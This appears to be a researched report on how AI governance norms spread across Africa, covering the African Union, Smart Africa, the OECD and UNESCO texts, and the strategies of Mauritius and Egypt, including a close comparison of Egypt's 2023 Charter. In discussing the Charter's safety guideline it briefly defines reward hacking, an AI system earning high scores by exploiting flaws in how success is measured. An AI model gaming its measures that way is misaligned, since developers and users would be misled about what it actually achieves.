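# How AI norms spread among African states and regional bodies, and who sets them

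## How AI norms travel, and the bodies that carry them in Africa

An AI norm is a shared standard for how people should build, use or govern artificial intelligence, whether or not it is written into law. African governments began writing such norms down in 2018, when Mauritius produced the continent's first national AI strategy. By December 2026, about seventeen African states had national strategies, the African Union had one for the whole continent, and Ethiopia, Morocco and Kenya had draft AI bills.

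Much of the vocabulary in these documents, such as transparency, accountability and tiers of risk, had already appeared in texts from Paris and Brussels, and foreign aid agencies often helped with the drafting. Critics conclude that African governments copy. A rival explanation is that countries with similar problems write similar plans. Choosing between these explanations requires some understanding of what political scientists call norm diffusion, the process by which one government's choice changes the likelihood that others will make the same choice.

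### Plans, soft law and statutes

An AI strategy, which some governments call a national AI policy, is a published plan for developing and governing AI. It creates no offence and gives nobody a right to sue, even someone wronged by an algorithm. An AI bill becomes binding only when a legislature enacts it as a statute. Soft law means charters, guidelines and recommendations that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. Scholars disagree about whether strategies are soft law. Munga and Quansah (2025) count them as soft law in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, treat a strategy as a statement of aims that comes before legislation, hard or soft.

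Munga and Quansah found twelve strategies and three policies among the fifteen national AI documents published by September 2025. The contents of the two types were much alike, although in principle a strategy is a road map and a policy lays down more specific principles.

These texts bind nobody, but it matters who writes them because they can shape later laws. Their writers choose which problems to address and which terms to use, and sometimes which body will regulate AI. The European Commission published a communication on AI in April 2018, and an expert group then wrote ethics guidelines at its request. In a plan of December 2018, the Commission hinted that existing safety and liability law might have gaps. Yilma and Wodajo trace the EU AI Act of 2024 back to that hint. Ethiopia's government described its 2024 AI policy as a foundation for later laws. The state AI institute that had developed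 the policy went on to draft a bill that would give the institute itself regulatory powers.

The news site iAfrica reported that the Ghanaian ministry in charge developed the country's AI strategy with support from GIZ FAIR Forward (the AI programme of Germany's development agency), Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the United Nations agencies UNDP and UNESCO, and a university laboratory in Kumasi. In its account of the launch, *Ghana launches national AI strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026), Ghana's Ministry of Communication named all of these except the British office as partners in carrying out the strategy. Organisations that help draft a strategy can therefore also have a role in the projects that follow.

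Still, most plans have not led to laws. In 2025 Yilma and Wodajo knew of AI bills only in Ethiopia and Morocco, and Morocco had no strategy before its bill. An outside body that shaped a country's strategy may well have had no further influence there.

### Four ways a norm can spread

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, sorted the ways policies spread between countries into four types: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They studied free-market and democratic reform, but researchers have since applied the scheme to many other policies.

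Coercion, or pressure, means that a powerful state or institution changes the incentives of a weaker one. The usual tool is conditional money. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank tie loans to reforms, and the EU ties membership to the adoption of its laws (Gilardi 2012, *Transnational diffusion*). Softer pressure works through expertise, when a dominant country or its agencies supply most of the ideas in a field. Technical assistance, meaning advice, drafting, workshops or staff that a donor provides or pays for, can work this way. Simmons and colleagues argue that to show pressure, a researcher must name the powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy, and trace the channel of influence. For an AI strategy, that channel would be a grant or loan agreement that makes the strategy a condition, or a clause that the funder is on record as wanting. Funding alone is weak evidence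 of pressure. Some governments take IMF loans because they want the conditions, which give them cover for reforms they already favour. In a study of Latin American pension reform that Gilardi cites, even countries that depended on the World Bank's money departed from its advice on important points.

Competition leads a government to follow its rivals for fear of losing investment or exports. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their closest competitors had signed. In Gilardi's example, a coffee exporter cares what other coffee exporters have signed, but not what steel exporters have. Signs of competition in an AI strategy would be a named rival, a ranking, an investment target or a promise of light rules. Ghana's president, John Mahama, launched the country's strategy with the aim of making it a leading AI hub for West Africa, and iAfrica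 reported a target of $18 billion in private investment. These aims fit competition, but they would be evidence of diffusion only if Ghana's drafters had reacted to a particular rival's move.

Learning means that officials change their beliefs about what works after seeing results elsewhere. A health ministry might compare smoking rates in countries with and without a ban before proposing one. Evidence of learning would be an account of what a foreign policy achieved, ideally with figures. Learning from AI strategies is difficult because few have run long enough to have measurable results. Officials also take shortcuts, looking at the most famous case or at whichever governments they already talk to. Outside organisations may arrange those contacts. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* records that officials from twelve African countries met in Nairobi in March 2026 to share their experiences.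 The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich states, organised the workshop with the French and British governments' aid arms, which helped pay for it. The OECD is using the findings for a policy toolkit that follows its own AI principles. Such an event can both help officials learn from their peers and put soft pressure on them.

Emulation, which organisation theorists call mimetic isomorphism, is the adoption of a model because it looks legitimate or modern, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The telling sign is a commitment that the adopter cannot carry out. Simmons and colleagues cite a study which found that many poor countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose only in rich ones. In an AI strategy, emulation would show up as an appeal to "international best practice" without evidence of results, or a list of principles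 with no budget, office or deadline. Simmons and colleagues admit that emulation is hard to distinguish from pressure when the model belongs to a powerful state.

With enough cases, statistics can distinguish the four mechanisms. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of all four, with the imitation of larger cities the shortest-lived. Africa has fewer than twenty national AI strategies and only eight years of history to study, so finding out why the strategies resemble each other requires reading them and asking the people who wrote them.

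### What counts as evidence of borrowing

Similar structure is the weakest evidence that AI norms have spread. Munga and Quansah found that every African country in their survey treated governance and talent as foundations for AI, with data, research and digital infrastructure close behind. A common template would produce that pattern, but so would a common shortage of engineers and computers. The statistician Francis Galton raised this difficulty in 1889, when he objected to a comparison of marriage customs because some of the tribes might have taken theirs from a single source. Gilardi makes the same point about policies that cluster in time or place, since governments may have faced the same shock at once.

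Contact before drafting is slightly better evidence of borrowing. Officials of the African Union and drafters of its AI strategy attended a dialogue that the OECD hosted in March 2024, a few months before the Union adopted the strategy. They could have borrowed ideas there, but their attendance doesn't show whether they did.

A citation shows that drafters knew of a model, but not necessarily that they studied it. The African Union's drafters named the EU AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as examples of practice to consider. As Yilma and Wodajo point out, Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced any such regulation. This suggests that the drafters included the list more to signal to the outside world than because they had read the models closely.

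An acknowledged role in drafting is much stronger evidence of who shaped a text. The OECD's source list for Ghana's 2023 text names Smart Africa, GIZ FAIR Forward and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, alongside the ministry. The list shows who took part but not who wrote which clause. Interviews with participants can fill that gap, though people may exaggerate or play down their own share.

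Copied wording can show where a passage came from. In tax law, for example, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that its own law mentioned the wishes of the Mexican legislature and blacklisted Venezuela, which was on Mexico's list. Such slips are stronger evidence of copying than shared stock phrases, because "trustworthy" and "human-centred" appear in so many AI documents that two texts can share them without either drafter having seen the other's work.

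### The African bodies

The African Union (AU) has fifty-five member states. Its Commission, the permanent secretariat, prepares texts, and its Executive Council of ministers, normally of foreign affairs, approves them. The Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, after a few months of hurried drafting. The OECD's database entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives 2025 to 2030 as the period for carrying it out. AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, runs programmes and writes policy papers. It issued its own AI roadmap in February 2025 as a companion to the strategy.

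The AU expects its members to "domesticate" the continental strategy. With a treaty, domestication normally means passing a law. Here it mostly means writing a national strategy that matches the continental one. Experience with an actual treaty gives little reason for confidence in either route. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014. According to Yilma and Wodajo, its members avoided ratifying it for ten years while passing domestic laws based on European models.

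The AU recognises eight regional economic communities, groups of neighbouring states that it regards as its building blocks. They include the East African Community and the Economic Community of West African States. Some can make rules that bind their members, whereas a continental strategy is not binding.

Smart Africa is an alliance of African governments, with private companies among its members and a secretariat in Kigali. It is separate from the AU but often works with it. Its AI blueprint is the other text that Munga and Quansah count as continental. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, Smart Africa, the AU and forty-nine countries endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence.

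### The outside texts, and the Brussels effect

Drafters in Africa refer most often to three outside texts. One is the OECD AI Principles of 2019, revised in 2024, which are soft law. They consist of five principles for those who build or run AI (inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and fairness; transparency; robustness and safety; accountability) and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. No African state belongs to the OECD, but non-members can sign up to the Principles.

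UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is also soft law, but African governments were among the 193 member states that adopted it in November 2021. It covers much of the same ground and adds the environment, culture and gender. To help states apply it, UNESCO offers the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, research and technical infrastructure, which ends in a report with recommendations. A finished report is a convenient starting point for a national strategy, so it is a plausible route for UNESCO's terms into national texts. Whether the report came before the strategy needs checking for each country. In Ghana, Citi Newsroom (2026) reported in February that the Cabinet had approved the strategy. The ministry and UNESCO held their public meeting on the country's RAM report later, on 31 March 2026, according to the Telecoms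 Chamber's *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026).

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the leading example of risk-based regulation, in which rules grow stricter with the harm a use of AI could do. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, carry heavy duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers of chatbots and makers of synthetic images must disclose that AI is involved, and most other uses carry no new duties. Developers of general-purpose models face separate rules, which are stricter for the most capable models.

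EU rules can affect other continents without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which firms find it cheaper to sell the EU-compliant product everywhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. Governments might do so because the EU's text is a useful model, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, because local firms already comply, or because the EU makes trade or other benefits depend on it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's significant trading partners were the most likely to pass similar laws. They expected a weaker *de facto* effect for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional,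 so African regulators could not count on products in those fields already complying with EU rules. The *de facto* effect also does not appear in strategies or bills, so a study of official texts will miss it.

### Which states have a strategy, and since when

The OECD drew up a list of African strategies in April 2026, and parts of it are now out of date. In June, Libya's Tripoli-based government announced a strategy for 2026–2030 and an ethics charter (Whitehead, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*, 2026). Rwanda's Cabinet approved a national AI agency the same month, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November, Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide its strategy (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026), and officials in Gabon reviewed a draft strategy with development partners (Whitehead,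 *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026). South Africa's Cabinet, by contrast, approved the withdrawal of a draft policy in June (SAnews, the state news agency, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). President Cyril Ramaphosa has since promised an AI action plan, according to SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026).

| Country | Year in the OECD's list | Rival dates, and changes up to December 2026 |
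|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | Government planned an update for 2026 |
| Egypt | 2020 | Yilma and Wodajo: 2019. Second edition 2025 |
| Rwanda | 2022 | Yilma and Wodajo: 2023. Cabinet approval of an AI agency, June 2026 |
| Tunisia | 2022 | |
| Benin | 2023 | |
| Ghana | 2023 | Yilma and Wodajo: 2022. Cabinet approval February 2026, launch April 2026 |
| Senegal | 2023 | |
| Zimbabwe | 2023 and 2026 (two entries) | Cabinet approval of an AI charter, November 2026 |
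| Algeria | 2024 | Yilma and Wodajo: 2021 |
| Ethiopia | 2024 | |
| Mauritania | 2024 | |
| Zambia | 2024 | |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2025 | 2024 in the OECD's own source list |
| Kenya | 2025 | |
| Lesotho | 2025 | Also on the OECD's list of strategies under development |
| Libya | 2025 | Munga and Quansah: 2024. Strategy for 2026–2030 announced June 2026 |
| Nigeria | 2025 | Munga and Quansah: 2024 |
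| Namibia | Absent | Munga and Quansah: 2025 |
| South Africa | Under development (2024) | Draft out in March 2026; Cabinet approval of its withdrawal, June 2026 |
| Togo, Uganda | Under development | |
| Tanzania | Absent | Munga and Quansah: draft, 2025 |
| Gabon | Absent | Draft under review, November 2026 |

Sources date Ghana's AI strategy differently. The OECD cites a text for 2023–2033, Yilma and Wodajo date the strategy to 2022, and the version that Mahama launched in April 2026 runs from 2025 to 2035. Each date is defensible, depending on whether one counts drafting, approval or publication. The one-year gaps for Egypt and Rwanda probably have the same cause, though neither the OECD nor Yilma and Wodajo explain their choice of year.

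These discrepancies in dates matter for tracing borrowing, because a government can only copy a text that already exists. By the OECD's dates, Ghana had a strategy two years before Kenya, but by the launch date, Ghana's strategy came a year after Kenya's. Algeria's two dates are three years apart, so its strategy could have come before or after those of Rwanda, Tunisia, Benin and Senegal.

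## Mauritius and Egypt: the first national strategies

Mauritius published its AI strategy in November 2018, six months before the OECD adopted its AI Principles and three years before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, so the strategy could not have been copied from either text. Egypt's Cabinet approved a National Council for Artificial Intelligence a year later, in November 2019, and Egypt had probably signed up to the OECD Principles by the time the Council's strategy was published. Neither government had a continental strategy to follow, but Egyptian officials took part in drafting the international texts.

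### Mauritius: a growth plan written in a month

The Mauritian strategy began with the national budget of June 2018, in which the finance minister announced a Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council, with members from government, business and abroad, and a steering committee under the Prime Minister's Office, according to Défi Media's *Budget 2018-19* (2018). The minister wanted AI, blockchain and financial technology to become a new "growth pole", and argued that digital technology lets small economies skip older stages of industrial development.

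The Secretary to the Cabinet chaired the steering committee, and three working groups reported to it. The group on AI met seven times in one month, according to the OECD's *Mauritius AI Strategy* (2025), an entry that Mauritius's contact point added to the OECD's policy database. The finance ministry gave logistical and administrative support, and the Economic Development Board, a state agency, acted as secretariat and wrote the report. *AI–Citizens' relationship* (Hendawy and Ansari, 2023), a comparison of the Mauritian and Egyptian strategies, describes the members as senior ministers and advisers. The OECD entry adds that they came from different ministries and backgrounds, but neither source names them.

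A Mauritian agency drafted the strategy. The only sign of outside help is a report in the newspaper L'Express, published while the strategy was in preparation, that the technology minister, Yogida Sawmynaden, was drawing on the help of Satyam Priyadarshy, an AI expert. Advising the minister does not mean he drafted the strategy, and the OECD's account of the drafting mentions no consultant or donor.

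The group was trying to solve economic problems. Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a summary on a policy-tracking site, lists them as falling productivity, an ageing and shrinking population and moderate growth. The group chose sectors where it thought AI could help, chiefly manufacturing, health care, financial technology, agriculture, transport and the ocean economy, and analysed the strengths and weaknesses of each. It proposed projects such as AI for the energy supply and blockchain for tax payments and land registration.

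The Commonwealth's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, another database summary, describes the other proposals. Start-ups would get matching grants, tax credits, equity finance and training grants. Mauritius would bring in foreign experts at first, then build an AI campus for about a hundred students, and universities would make programming compulsory in every subject. A permanent committee would deal with ethics, and a special working group would amend the data protection law. The AI Council, with ten members, would oversee the projects and measure their social and economic effects. The finance minister had announced the Council five months earlier, so here the working group was adding detail to a decision the government had already made.

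The evidence that Mauritius's strategy drew on foreign models is thin. An older version of the Commonwealth's record lists Canada, India and New Zealand in a field for policies that the strategy "mirrored", but the newer version has "n/a" there. The Mauritian group could have read Canada's strategy, which was published in March 2017, but neither version of the record identifies a passage or structure that came from any of the three countries.

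According to the OECD's second and fuller entry, *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), the strategy was partly a response to other countries racing to bring AI into their economies, and was meant to keep Mauritius from being left behind. This suggests that competition was a motive, although the entry names no rival.

Hadebe and Chetty (2025), in *Decoding Mauritius' National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, found the strategy weak on human rights, gender equity, disability and environmental harm, and presented these as gaps for the government to fill. The gaps are also to be expected in a 2018 text, because OECD and UNESCO members had not yet agreed the recommendations that made these themes standard in AI policy.

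### What became of the Mauritian plan

Mauritius's contact point added both OECD entries on the strategy on the same day in July 2025, but the entries contradict each other. One lists the strategy as "proposed or under development" and evaluated, while the other lists it as inactive and not evaluated. The fuller entry describes a strategy with no dedicated funding, no robust implementation plan and no clear lines of accountability. The AI Council never became a full institution. In 2022 the government set up a Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council with a broader remit, but it has not focused on the 2018 recommendations, partly because they would need a lot of money and cooperation between sectors.

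Diallo, Smith and colleagues, in *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa* (2025), credit the government's wider 2018 digital plan with convening the AI Council. The OECD entry is the better authority here, since it came from the Mauritian government, and L'Express supports it. In an interview L'Express published in April 2026, the interviewee cited a policy paper's finding that the Council never received statutory authority, and blamed this for seven lost years. Yet in 2022, though the strategy had largely not been carried out, Mauritius ranked first in Africa and 57th of 181 countries in the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of governments' readiness for AI, as Diallo and colleagues report. The index also measures infrastructure and data, so the strategy alone did not account for the ranking, but a government could do well in such an index without carrying out its plan.

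Mauritius's 2025–2026 budget set aside 25 million Mauritian rupees for AI in the public sector and for an AI Unit in the technology ministry. On 9 April 2026 the government launched its planned update, a new national strategy, together with the FAIR Guidelines (Fairness, Accountability, Inclusiveness and Integrity, and Responsibility). TechCabal's *Mauritius' new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional* reports that the guidelines cover the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement. Despite the article's title, neither document is a statute.

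The Economic Development Board wrote the first strategy largely on its own, but a UN agency, UNDP, supported the second. In March 2026, less than four weeks before the launch and while the strategy was still in preparation, UNDP (2026) described how it had consulted energy companies, telecoms operators, banks, universities and start-ups using its standard method, the AI Landscape Assessment. After the launch, UNDP (2026) wrote that it had "played a central role" in supporting the strategy's development, while the ministry's AI Unit led the work. UNDP did not say who wrote the text. Its method consists of a readiness assessment, then workshops, then a roadmap for carrying out the plan. If UNDP takes several governments through these steps, their strategies may be similar even if no drafter has read another country's text.

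In the L'Express interview, the speaker also gave a reason for the update that was missing in 2018, arguing that without a "credible, compatible governance framework" Mauritius would become a "regulatory blind-spot" rather than a trusted gateway. The worry is that foreign partners will avoid a country whose rules do not fit with theirs, whereas in 2018 ministers were worried about growth.

### Egypt's first strategy and its disputed date

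Sources give dates from 2019 to 2021 for Egypt's first strategy. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (2024) and Diallo and colleagues give 2019. The International Science Council (2026) and the Egyptian business news service Enterprise give 2021, and Hendawy and Ansari specify July of that year. The OECD's reference list shows how the confusion arose, because it includes the same file twice, once as a 2019 work by the National Council for AI and once as a 2021 work by the Government of Egypt.

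Most likely, the Cabinet approved the Council in November 2019, officials began work under the plan in 2020, and President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi launched the published text in 2021. A strategy from late 2019 would have come only a few months after the OECD Principles. By July 2021 the drafters had had two years to study the Principles, and Egypt had formally adhered to them that March, the first Arab or African country to do so.

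The minister of communications and information technology chairs the Council, whose members include officials, companies and independent experts. According to the OECD, the ministry and the Council led the drafting, and other government bodies, businesses, universities and technical specialists took part. The OECD mentions no donor or consultant as a drafter. It thought civil society and citizens should have had more of a say.

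The strategy has four pillars: AI for government, AI for development, capacity building and international relations. Its first phase, from 2020 to 2023, was for pilot projects and training. Two more phases, on research and market growth, were to run to 2030. Egypt carried out some of this plan. The ministry's Applied Innovation Centre, the main body for carrying out the strategy, built a system that transcribes speech in the courts. By the end of 2022, a nine-month course run with the French engineering school EPITA had trained 600 people. Egyptian officials told the OECD that the strategy had had a budget since 2020, mostly for the communications ministry. But the government published no dedicated figure, and other ministries had no clear instructions on what to contribute.

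Foreign governments appear in the record at this later stage. In July 2021 the ministry signed a twinning agreement with AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI centre, whose staff would train Egyptians in its methods, help set up an Egyptian equivalent and monitor it for a year. In November 2021 Egypt and France signed a declaration on cooperation in AI. The Singapore agreement is good evidence of deliberate transfer, because Egypt chose a particular institution and arranged for its staff to teach its methods. However, Egypt was importing a way of running a research centre rather than a set of rules.

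### The second edition

The OECD did its review as part of a three-year programme it had agreed with Egypt in October 2021. One aim of the programme was to bring Egypt closer to OECD standards. OECD staff interviewed officials, academics and companies in Egypt in November 2022. The staff recommended that any new strategy include funding, action plans, targets and a timetable for reporting results, and that it match the OECD Principles.

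The Council issued a second edition on 22 January 2025, six weeks after the minister announced it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. It covers 2025 to 2030, replacing the later phases of the first. Its targets for 2030 are for information and communications technology to make up 7.7% of GDP and for Egypt to have 30,000 AI experts and more than 250 start-ups, according to the OECD's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The government also plans a national foundation model (a large AI model on which others can build applications) and a new regulatory system.

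The OECD had asked for numerical targets, but a government revising a plan without them might well add some unprompted, so their inclusion is weak evidence of the OECD's influence. Digital Watch's *Egypt's national AI strategy* reports that the ministry developed the second edition with "national and international partners" but does not name them in describing the drafting. Outsiders evidently took part, but there is no public account of who they were or what they wrote.

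### The Charter, principle by principle

Between the two strategies, in April 2023, Egypt's National Council for AI adopted the *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI*. The Charter is the best document from either country for tracing a template because it is short, exists in full in English, and names the foreign texts it used. It lists guidelines by the OECD, UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the engineers' association IEEE, the EU, Singapore, Britain, the United States and Australia. The Council called the Charter Egypt's interpretation of these texts, adapted to local conditions.

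The Council also said it wanted a charter both to let citizens know what to expect of AI and to signal Egypt's readiness to investors and to the bodies that rank countries on AI. Governments rarely admit to the second motive in writing. It fits emulation, since the Charter would make Egypt look responsible to outsiders, and also competition for investment.

The Charter has 13 general guidelines and 16 implementation guidelines, each tagged with one of five principles. The table lists each principle beside its closest match among the OECD's five principles and among the ten in UNESCO's Recommendation.

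| Charter (2023) | Nearest OECD principle (2019) | Nearest UNESCO principles (2021) | What the Charter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; part of human-centred values and fairness | Sustainability | Adds poverty, hunger, illiteracy and corruption; omits human rights and democratic values |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability; awareness and literacy | Tells developers to choose simpler models when in doubt |
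| Fairness | Part of human-centred values and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination | Includes the right to challenge an AI's decision, which the OECD puts under transparency; adds duties for foreign firms |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Adds impact assessments and ministry supervision of government projects |
| Security and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination | Groups consent to data use and human control under safety |

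The Charter's five headings look closer to the OECD's five principles than to UNESCO's ten, but headings alone are weak evidence. Two of UNESCO's principles, proportionality and multi-stakeholder governance, have no heading of their own in the Charter, although the Council promised a public consultation before each revision.

The wording of the guidelines is much better evidence. The OECD's safety principle covers "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The Charter's first implementation guideline repeats almost the whole sentence but adds "reward hacking", which is when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. Another guideline gives people the right to contest a decision on the basis of "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors" behind it, which is the OECD's phrase. A guideline on risk management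 lists "privacy, digital security, safety, and bias" in the same order as the OECD. The guideline on job losses copies an OECD recommendation on retraining and support for displaced workers, but the OECD addressed governments, while the Charter gives the duty to the owner of the AI system, whether a ministry or a company.

Four other guidelines follow UNESCO's Recommendation closely. The Charter and the Recommendation both contain the sentence "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves", followed by the same passage on human oversight. The Charter's guideline on translation software and voice assistants repeats UNESCO's warning about "endangered languages, local dialects, and tonal and cultural variations", but gives the task to developers instead of states. The guidelines on public awareness programmes and on scientists' access to data also share UNESCO's phrasing. Eight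 of the 29 guidelines reproduce distinctive wording from one of the two source texts. Such wording is unlikely to match by chance, and the Council's acknowledgement confirms the borrowing.

### What the Council left out and what it added

The words "human rights" do not appear in the Charter, although they are prominent in the texts that the Council was adapting. The OECD's second principle begins with respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. UNESCO wanted awareness programmes to cover the impact of AI on human rights, including children's rights, but the Charter's version lists machine-learning techniques instead. UNESCO asked states to consider "local customs and religious traditions" with due regard to the universality of human rights. The Charter requires foreign companies to adhere to local customs and to religious and social traditions, without mentioning human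 rights. UNESCO introduced the idea of "final human determination" for irreversible or life-and-death decisions, followed by a sentence against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Council extended human determination to every decision and left out that sentence.

One such omission could be a matter of length, since the Charter is only five pages long, but four are unlikely to be accidental. The omissions don't show who made the cuts or why. In discussing the second principle, the OECD says the Charter reflects elements of it and does not mention the missing rights. In *Empowering Africa*, Gikunda and Kute (2024) raised a related doubt about whether the first strategy dealt adequately with mass surveillance and censorship by the government.

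The Council's additions are mostly practical. Any AI project should ideally start with a pilot that has criteria for success. Teams need at least one expert in the field where the system will be used. Before approving a government project, officials must ask whether AI is the best solution or something cheaper and more reliable would do, and they must not use AI to patch up a broken process. Foreign companies must train their models on local data and test them properly before selling them in Egypt. The communications ministry should commission and supervise government AI projects. Some of these rules may come from other texts on the Council's list, such as Singapore's, but they don't match the OECD's or UNESCO's principles closely enough to show that the Council borrowed them from either.

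The Charter asks only for extra measures in "sensitive or mission-critical" applications, which it does not define, and does not follow the EU's tiers of risk. The Council mentioned the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, as the first of the binding standards it expected.

The Charter is not binding either. It relies on existing law to protect personal data, but when the OECD published its 2024 review, the government had still not issued the regulations needed to enforce its 2020 data protection law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Egyptian Charter for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, including design requirements*, the Charter was the first phase of a plan to regulate AI. Egypt has since added guidelines on generative AI and on trustworthy AI, which the OECD's *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* lists as companion documents.

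It is unclear whether UNESCO has applied its Readiness Assessment Methodology in Egypt. Neither the Charter nor the OECD's list of Egypt's work with UNESCO mentions an assessment. The wording the Charter shares with UNESCO comes from the Recommendation, so it is not evidence that an assessment took place.

### Egypt in the chair

Egypt had helped to negotiate the OECD and UNESCO texts that the Council adapted. According to the OECD, Egypt contributed to the final drafting of the AI Principles in 2019, two years before it signed up to them. It also held the vice-chair of the expert group that prepared UNESCO's first draft on AI ethics. There is no record of how much wording Egyptian officials contributed, and their role could have been anything from writing a clause to attending a meeting.

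Egypt also proposed and chaired the African Union's working group on AI. The group first met in 2019, as Hendawy and Ansari note, before Egypt had published its own strategy. According to the OECD, the group aimed to form a common African position on ethics, education and economic effects, create a shared framework for training, and carry out large joint projects in fields such as agriculture. It also had to draft a continental strategy. Egypt launched a similar Arab League group, whose meetings produced a first draft of a common Arab strategy.

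These posts served a national goal, since international relations was one of the four pillars of Egypt's strategy. In the Charter, the Council described Egypt as leading teams in both organisations to "unify ethical recommendations for AI". The OECD advised Egypt to go on coordinating the development of AI strategies in African and Arab countries. An Egyptian official could therefore plausibly have taken OECD language to an AU meeting without OECD staff present, but the OECD's account does not show which passages of the AU's 2024 strategy, if any, came from Egypt. Five years passed between the group's first meeting and the adoption of that strategy, so the group's early work may not have produced a text the AU could use.

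The clearest trace of Egypt's influence on another national text is in Mauritania. The contents page of the Government of Mauritania's *The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Mauritania 2025* (2024) lists a chapter on Egypt, alongside chapters on Benin, Qatar, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The document dates from July 2024, so its drafters must have consulted Egypt's first strategy or its Charter, not the second edition. The chapter shows that they studied Egypt, but not what they adopted. Egypt has also continued to present its work abroad, and in August 2026 it submitted the second edition to a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency.

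There is no comparable evidence for the Mauritian strategy. Scholars regularly call it Africa's first, but that does not mean later drafters used it, and some may not have known about it. Diallo and colleagues point out that Stanford University's 2021 AI Index, a widely read annual survey, listed only Kenya and Tunisia as African countries that had announced AI strategies. It left out Mauritius and Egypt, and Stanford did not correct this until 2023. Omitting Egypt was a mistake only if its strategy really dates from 2019, but Mauritius had published its strategy more than two years before the index.

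## Smart Africa: a blueprint, a declaration and a policy template

*Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021) used Mauritius's strategy, alongside Danish and Indian policy, as an example of fitting AI to a country's own priorities. The three consultants wrote it for Smart Africa, the Kigali-based alliance of African governments. The alliance has since helped produce a continental declaration on AI, set up an advisory council and planned a model AI policy for its members.

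### Members and money

Smart Africa was founded in 2013 and aims to create a single digital market across the continent by 2030, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to speak at Pan African AI Summit* (2026). GIZ counted 40 member states in its April 2025 project paper, *Smart Africa*, and the alliance had 42 by that November. The Ghanaian Times' figure of 31 is out of date.

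35Nord's press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists 42 heads of state on the alliance's board, which Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs. The board also includes an African Union commissioner, the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and representatives of companies and development partners. Outsiders thus have seats on the board, whereas at the African Union the member states' own ministers approve texts.

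Smart Africa has two documented sources of outside money. Germany's development ministry, BMZ, has commissioned GIZ to run a project with the alliance from June 2024 to May 2027. GIZ also helped the alliance's training arm, the Smart Africa Digital Academy, secure a $20 million grant from the World Bank. GIZ's paper does not give the value of the BMZ commission, so Germany's share of the alliance's resources is unclear.

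### Who made the Blueprint

South Africa led the work on the Blueprint as its flagship project within the alliance, and President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a foreword. The country still has no national AI policy.

Sedola, Pescino and Greene worked for GFA Consulting. Eight people edited their text: a South African official, three academics from the University of Johannesburg, two advisers from GIZ's FAIR Forward programme and two Smart Africa staff members. The acknowledgements thank BMZ for its "valuable support" but give no sum. They also thank fifteen contributors, including Intel, Microsoft, the messaging company Syniverse, the World Bank, the African Union and the mobile operators' trade body GSMA. Rwanda and Uganda are the only governments on that list. The library record for Smart Africa's *Artificial Intelligence for Africa* (2021) gives the publication date as 10 November 2021.

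### What it recommends

Sedola and colleagues worried that African countries would be excluded, because they expected the United States, China and Europe to take most of the profits from AI and "dominate policy debates". They wanted African countries to develop their own AI for local problems and to agree a common position for international talks.

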